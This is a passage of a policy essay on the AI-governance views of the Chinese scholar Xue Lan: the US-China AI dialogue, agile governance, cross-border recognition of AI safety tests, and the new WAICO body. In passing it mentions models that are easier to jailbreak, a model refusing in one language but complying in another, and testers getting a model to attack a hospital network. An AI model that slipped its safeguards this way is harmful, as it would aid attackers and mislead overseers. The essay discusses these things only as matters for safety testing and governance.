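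The broader version would be more useful, but it is hard to see how it could be non-political. A government that warns a rival about a dangerous ability also reveals what its best model can do, and perhaps how far ahead that model is. Each government would therefore have a reason to say little and to study the other's disclosures for intelligence.

Even the narrower channel lacked working rules. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will the US and China Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?"), listed the missing parts as a shared definition of major risk, a deadline for reporting, a list of the information to share, and some consequence for failing to report. A person involved in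 the Chinese negotiations told the commentator that there had been too little time in September and that the specifics would have to wait until November.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the next leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these practices would begin to address the separate testing methods Xue complains about. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

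Bessent also reported a definite result, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

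The rivalry has not prevented agreement. Within about six months of the Beijing summit, the two governments had a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle on military AI, even as Washington tightened its chip controls. But they have not produced anything that one side could check the other against.

### How Xue's tone changed from 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration described its technology controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a narrow set of technologies. Xue criticised this policy in 2024 by asking what really counted as a small yard, according to Geopolitechs, and called for more cooperation between the United States and China. In asking this, he accepted that some controls may be legitimate but disputed how far they extend. By October 2026 he was accusing the leading power of seeking technological hegemony and presenting a blockade as governance.

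Xue was also more open about China's weaknesses in 2024. He said that many Chinese language models were foreign open-source models in a new "shell", that American export bans were severely limiting the country's supply of computing power, and that the gap with the United States had widened. The 2026 essay mentions no Chinese weaknesses and presents China as one of two full-stack powers.

Some of the change reflects events. Chinese developers have become much stronger, and the American programme of full-stack exports did not exist in 2024. But Xue's tone did not harden steadily. On 30 April 2026 he spoke at a meeting on existential risks from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. According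 to the transcript, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue called international efforts "fragmented". He gave uncertainty about the risks as one reason and repeated two from 2024, slow governance and geopolitics. He did not blame either country for the rivalry.

Sanders reminded Xue that he had once called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room", and asked how countries could cooperate despite it. Xue rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. He said the real race is among companies to provide better models at less risk to society. He proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He also wanted them to help poorer countries gain access to AI. His October proposals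 overlap with these, but he explained the obstacles very differently. In April he treated the race as an inaccurate story, whereas in October he treated it as one side's deliberate strategy.

A month before the Washington meeting, Xue spoke at the 2026 China Development Forum about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026), he cited an evaluation that found security problems in 36.8 per cent of 3,984 add-on "skills" for the agent tool OpenClaw. He recommended restricting what agents may access and monitoring them throughout a task. The summary of his remarks does not mention rivalry, but another panellist, the consultant Joshua Ramo, criticised the race mentality.

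Xue's tone probably depended as much on his audience as on the date. In April, speaking to Americans, he was conciliatory. In July, he said in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present, and praised the vision and foresight of Xi Jinping's approach. The October essay was also for Chinese readers.

The middle part of Xue's piece follows the government's position closely. After describing the problems, he presents Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July as the systematic answer to them. Xue writes that China is filling a vacuum while the supply of safety governance elsewhere shrinks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the work of the international network, which finished its first testing guidance the same year. His objection to stretching the idea of national security is also standard in Chinese diplomacy.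 These passages are best read as a statement of China's case by someone who advises its government.

The essay is more independent of the Chinese government's position on the role of the UN. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, stressed the UN's central role in AI governance and said China was willing to continue its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua. Xue supports both, but he has doubts about the UN and so wants it to have a narrower role. It would concentrate on core tasks, such as helping countries build their capacity, and leave the most sensitive questions to the great powers and small groups of states.

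## How would Xue Lan connect the forums, and could it work?

A UN with fewer tasks would depend more on the other forums, and somebody would have to carry results between them. Xue and Zhao had already taken up this problem in a 2024 article, which proposed that governments agree on principles first, regulate AI by category and adjust the rules quickly, build connecting bodies, and let technical communities govern themselves.

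The order makes sense because governments can agree that AI should be safe long before they agree on a test for safety. Categories keep the detailed work manageable, since a homework tutor and a model that can write malware need different rules. Engineers also know more than diplomats about how to test either one. But quick revision and technical self-government increase the number of people writing rules, so the plan depends heavily on the connecting bodies. The Chinese phrase for this idea is 中间连接, "connection in the middle", and Xue's 2026 essay uses the same word for "middle" in describing the missing middle layer (中间层).

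### Agile governance

Xue helped develop the concept of agile governance in Chinese policymaking. He admits that the phrase sounds odd, because people expect governance to be slow and formal. He explained it to the podcaster Kaiser Kuo in *Agile Governance* in 2026. A regulator normally reviews all the evidence, tries to leave no gaps, consults experts and stakeholders, and takes the draft through due process. AI products change before the resulting rule comes out. Xue therefore wants regulators to move fast and give up trying to be comprehensive, or accurate about everything. He also wants them to stop playing cat and mouse with companies and to prefer light-touch tools.

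This suits a single government, which can correct a bad rule soon after issuing it. It is harder between governments. If China revised its safety test twice a year, a country that had agreed to accept Chinese results would soon no longer know what it was accepting. The agreement would have to cover the body that writes the test and its procedure for changing it, not just one version. Partnership with companies helps a regulator learn about a model, but a foreign government may distrust a test that the regulator ran with one of its own country's leading companies.

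### Layers and interface rules

In his October essay, Xue assigns each kind of forum a different layer of work. The UN would keep to core tasks such as capacity building. The great powers and small groups of states would address the most sensitive questions, while international standards bodies and national research institutes would handle technical standards and the recognition of evaluations.

The layers need what Xue calls interface rules, rules for how one forum recognises or adopts another's results. He asks how a UN process would recognise an evaluation standard written by a standards body, and how the results of great-power talks would become multilateral rules. He warns that without interface rules, layering will only make fragmentation worse.

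He does not explain why, but a strict division of labour removes the backup that overlapping forums provide. The UN might train officials in forty countries to use a test that the standards body had already withdrawn, or the United States and China might agree on a definition of a serious incident that differed from everyone else's.

Xue leaves both of his questions unanswered. He also assigns the recognition of evaluations to standards bodies and research institutes in one passage and to WAICO in another, without saying which layer WAICO belongs to. The two passages could be consistent if standards bodies wrote the test methods, institutes ran the tests, and WAICO's members agreed to accept the results.

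### How a test in one country could count in another

Suppose Indonesia requires a safety test before its hospitals may use an AI agent. A laboratory in Shanghai has already tested whether the model behind the agent will help a user break into computer networks. Indonesia would like to rely on that result.

The two governments first have to agree on the test method, including how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). They also have to agree on which languages to test, because a model that refuses a request in Chinese may comply with it in Indonesian.

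Indonesia could accept the laboratory's measurements and still set its own pass mark. OECD countries have had a similar arrangement for chemicals since 1981. They accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice, but each government decides whether to permit the chemical. For AI, accepting test results would be an easier first step than accepting another government's decision.

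Next, Indonesia needs reasons to trust the tester. In many industries, an accreditation body inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment and records, and accreditation bodies in different countries check one another. For AI, laboratories in both countries could also test the same model separately and compare results. The Shanghai laboratory would have to disclose any money it receives from the developer.

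The governments also have to agree on access to the model, because the laboratory must have tested the version that the hospitals will run. This is fairly simple to check with an open model. A digital fingerprint of the files can prove that the versions match, and Indonesian researchers can download the model and repeat part of the test. With a closed model, they depend on the developer, which may change the model without telling them. But anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, so the governments would have to specify in their agreement which changes invalidate a test result.

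Finally, they need a procedure for disputes. If Indonesian testers later got the model to attack a hospital network, Indonesia would want to suspend recognition at once, while China would want to see the evidence and reply. A laboratory in a third country could repeat the test. Somebody would also have to warn the other governments that had accepted the original result.

At the UN, the result could count only as evidence, because neither the Global Dialogue nor the scientific panel licenses models. The panel would need a rule about which tests it may cite. It could require, for example, a published method, an accredited tester and a repeat by a laboratory from outside the first group of countries. This would especially help governments that have no laboratory of their own and otherwise have to take the developer's word. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xue presented a draft index of AI capacity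 in 92 countries, which showed that regulatory institutions and participation in international standards were unevenly distributed, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

### A comparison with food safety

World trade law already has a working interface rule, though Xue does not mention it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in force since 1995, relies on outside bodies to write standards. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run by two UN agencies, writes those for food. Codex standards are voluntary, but the WTO presumes that a country's food rules are lawful if they conform to them. A country that wants stricter rules must justify them scientifically. An importing country must also accept an exporting country's different methods if the exporter can show that they achieve the importer's chosen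 level of protection.

A few clauses therefore give legal weight to voluntary standards, and an AI agreement could do the same for evaluation standards. However, governments fought harder over Codex standards once they had legal consequences. In 1995, Codex adopted standards for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, over European opposition. The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on such beef and won in 1998. The EU kept the ban, and the two countries responded with tariffs on European goods.

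Xue thinks the recognition of evaluations has the most international consensus and is fairly manageable politically. The hormone dispute suggests this may be true only while little depends on the results. A country that ignores a WTO ruling also risks losing trade, whereas Xue's plan includes no comparable penalty for a government that refuses to accept a valid test.

### WAICO on paper

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 along with a thirteen-point plan for AI governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37, most of them in Asia and Africa. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or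 any member of the EU. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 countries, Xinhua reported.

The signing did not bring WAICO into operation, because the agreement enters into force only after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. China was the first country to ratify it, by a decision of its legislature on 6 November. No country had ratified the agreement when Xue's October essay called WAICO an important step.

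The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council works by consensus, but if that fails it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. In an organisation of 38, a meeting would need 26 members, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start work with only three members and become little more than a bilateral arrangement.

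WAICO's functions cover only civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, help members build capacity, encourage open-source development, and align governance rules and technical standards. None of these functions lets it inspect a developer or punish a member. Magliveras thinks it might one day produce binding rules, but its stated functions don't give it the executive power that Xue wants in the middle layer.

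Members are to pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. WAICO may also take money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. An AI developer could therefore help fund the organisation that recognises tests of its models.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) says it operates outside the UN system. Its functions include promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI, but neither WAICO nor the UN has to adopt the other's results.

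Xue wants WAICO to begin with two tasks. One is a technical framework for the mutual recognition of safety evaluations. The other is large-scale training with open models, which would build on the worldwide popularity of Chinese ones and produce measurable results. He also proposes that WAICO's first working groups deal with safety risks, including the use of AI to design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of human control.

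Mutual recognition inside WAICO would be largely one-sided without the United States, because it would mostly mean other governments accepting Chinese tests of Chinese models. In his July interview, translated by Pekingnology, Xue said that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop frontier models. Combining Xue's two tasks would help. WAICO could train people in Jakarta or Nairobi to test open models themselves, and China could agree to accept their findings, including the unfavourable ones.

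### Complement or rival?

In the same interview, Xue called it "a complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas. He said that because the UN has legitimacy, a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure faces moral condemnation. WAICO, he said, would help turn ideas into action. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative. Guterres also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

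Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions led by Beijing. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that WAICO could make China's approach, including state control of information, seem normal without replacing any existing forum. It could do this by bringing governments together, training officials and setting standards, and members could then promote that approach elsewhere. Xue's defence does not answer this objection, because WAICO could complement the UN and still change how WAICO's members vote there.

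Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, is less sure that WAICO will set many rules. She describes it as mostly a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it may serve China mainly by creating a group of states that support its positions at the UN, and by opening channels for Chinese AI. Norms would then spread with the infrastructure and the models. Her description fits Xue's own example of a benefit that people can feel, which is Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system already in use in 30 countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly argues that China's governance proposals would lack traction without its popular models.

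Despite these criticisms, joining WAICO can still make sense for a government with few engineers and little computing power, which may reasonably care more about access to AI than about who wrote the standards. Singapore is not on SESEC's list of members, but the head of a digital-economy institute there told Xinhua that South-East Asian countries want an open system in which they can use AI and also help to make the rules. He added that governance concerned only with risk could create a new technological inequality. WAICO's agreement gives members a vote in the Council, but it is too early to know whether they would vote against China.

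### A middle layer without the United States

WAICO's 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's membership. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 have nearly half of the world's land and population, though China accounts for much of that. WAICO can fairly claim to speak for many of the developing countries that Xue says are absent from AI governance, but its claim to speak for the world is weak.

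It has no authority over American developers, but its members could gain some influence by adopting similar rules at home. If Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa all required a recognised evaluation before a public agency could buy a model, American companies would have a commercial reason to submit to one. Each country would still have to pass its own rules and keep them while Washington offered it a complete package of American AI.

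WAICO could do more about Chinese models. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western models. If WAICO led Chinese developers to test more rigorously, people outside its membership would also benefit, because Chinese open models are spreading around the world.

WAICO could also connect with the Western institutes before Washington and Beijing agree on anything. Its Council may admit non-member states as observers. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the ten-member testing network that Britain coordinates, so it could propose the network's published guidance as the starting point for WAICO's test method. British or Japanese institutes could then more easily compare WAICO's results with their own, even if their governments were not ready to recognise those results.
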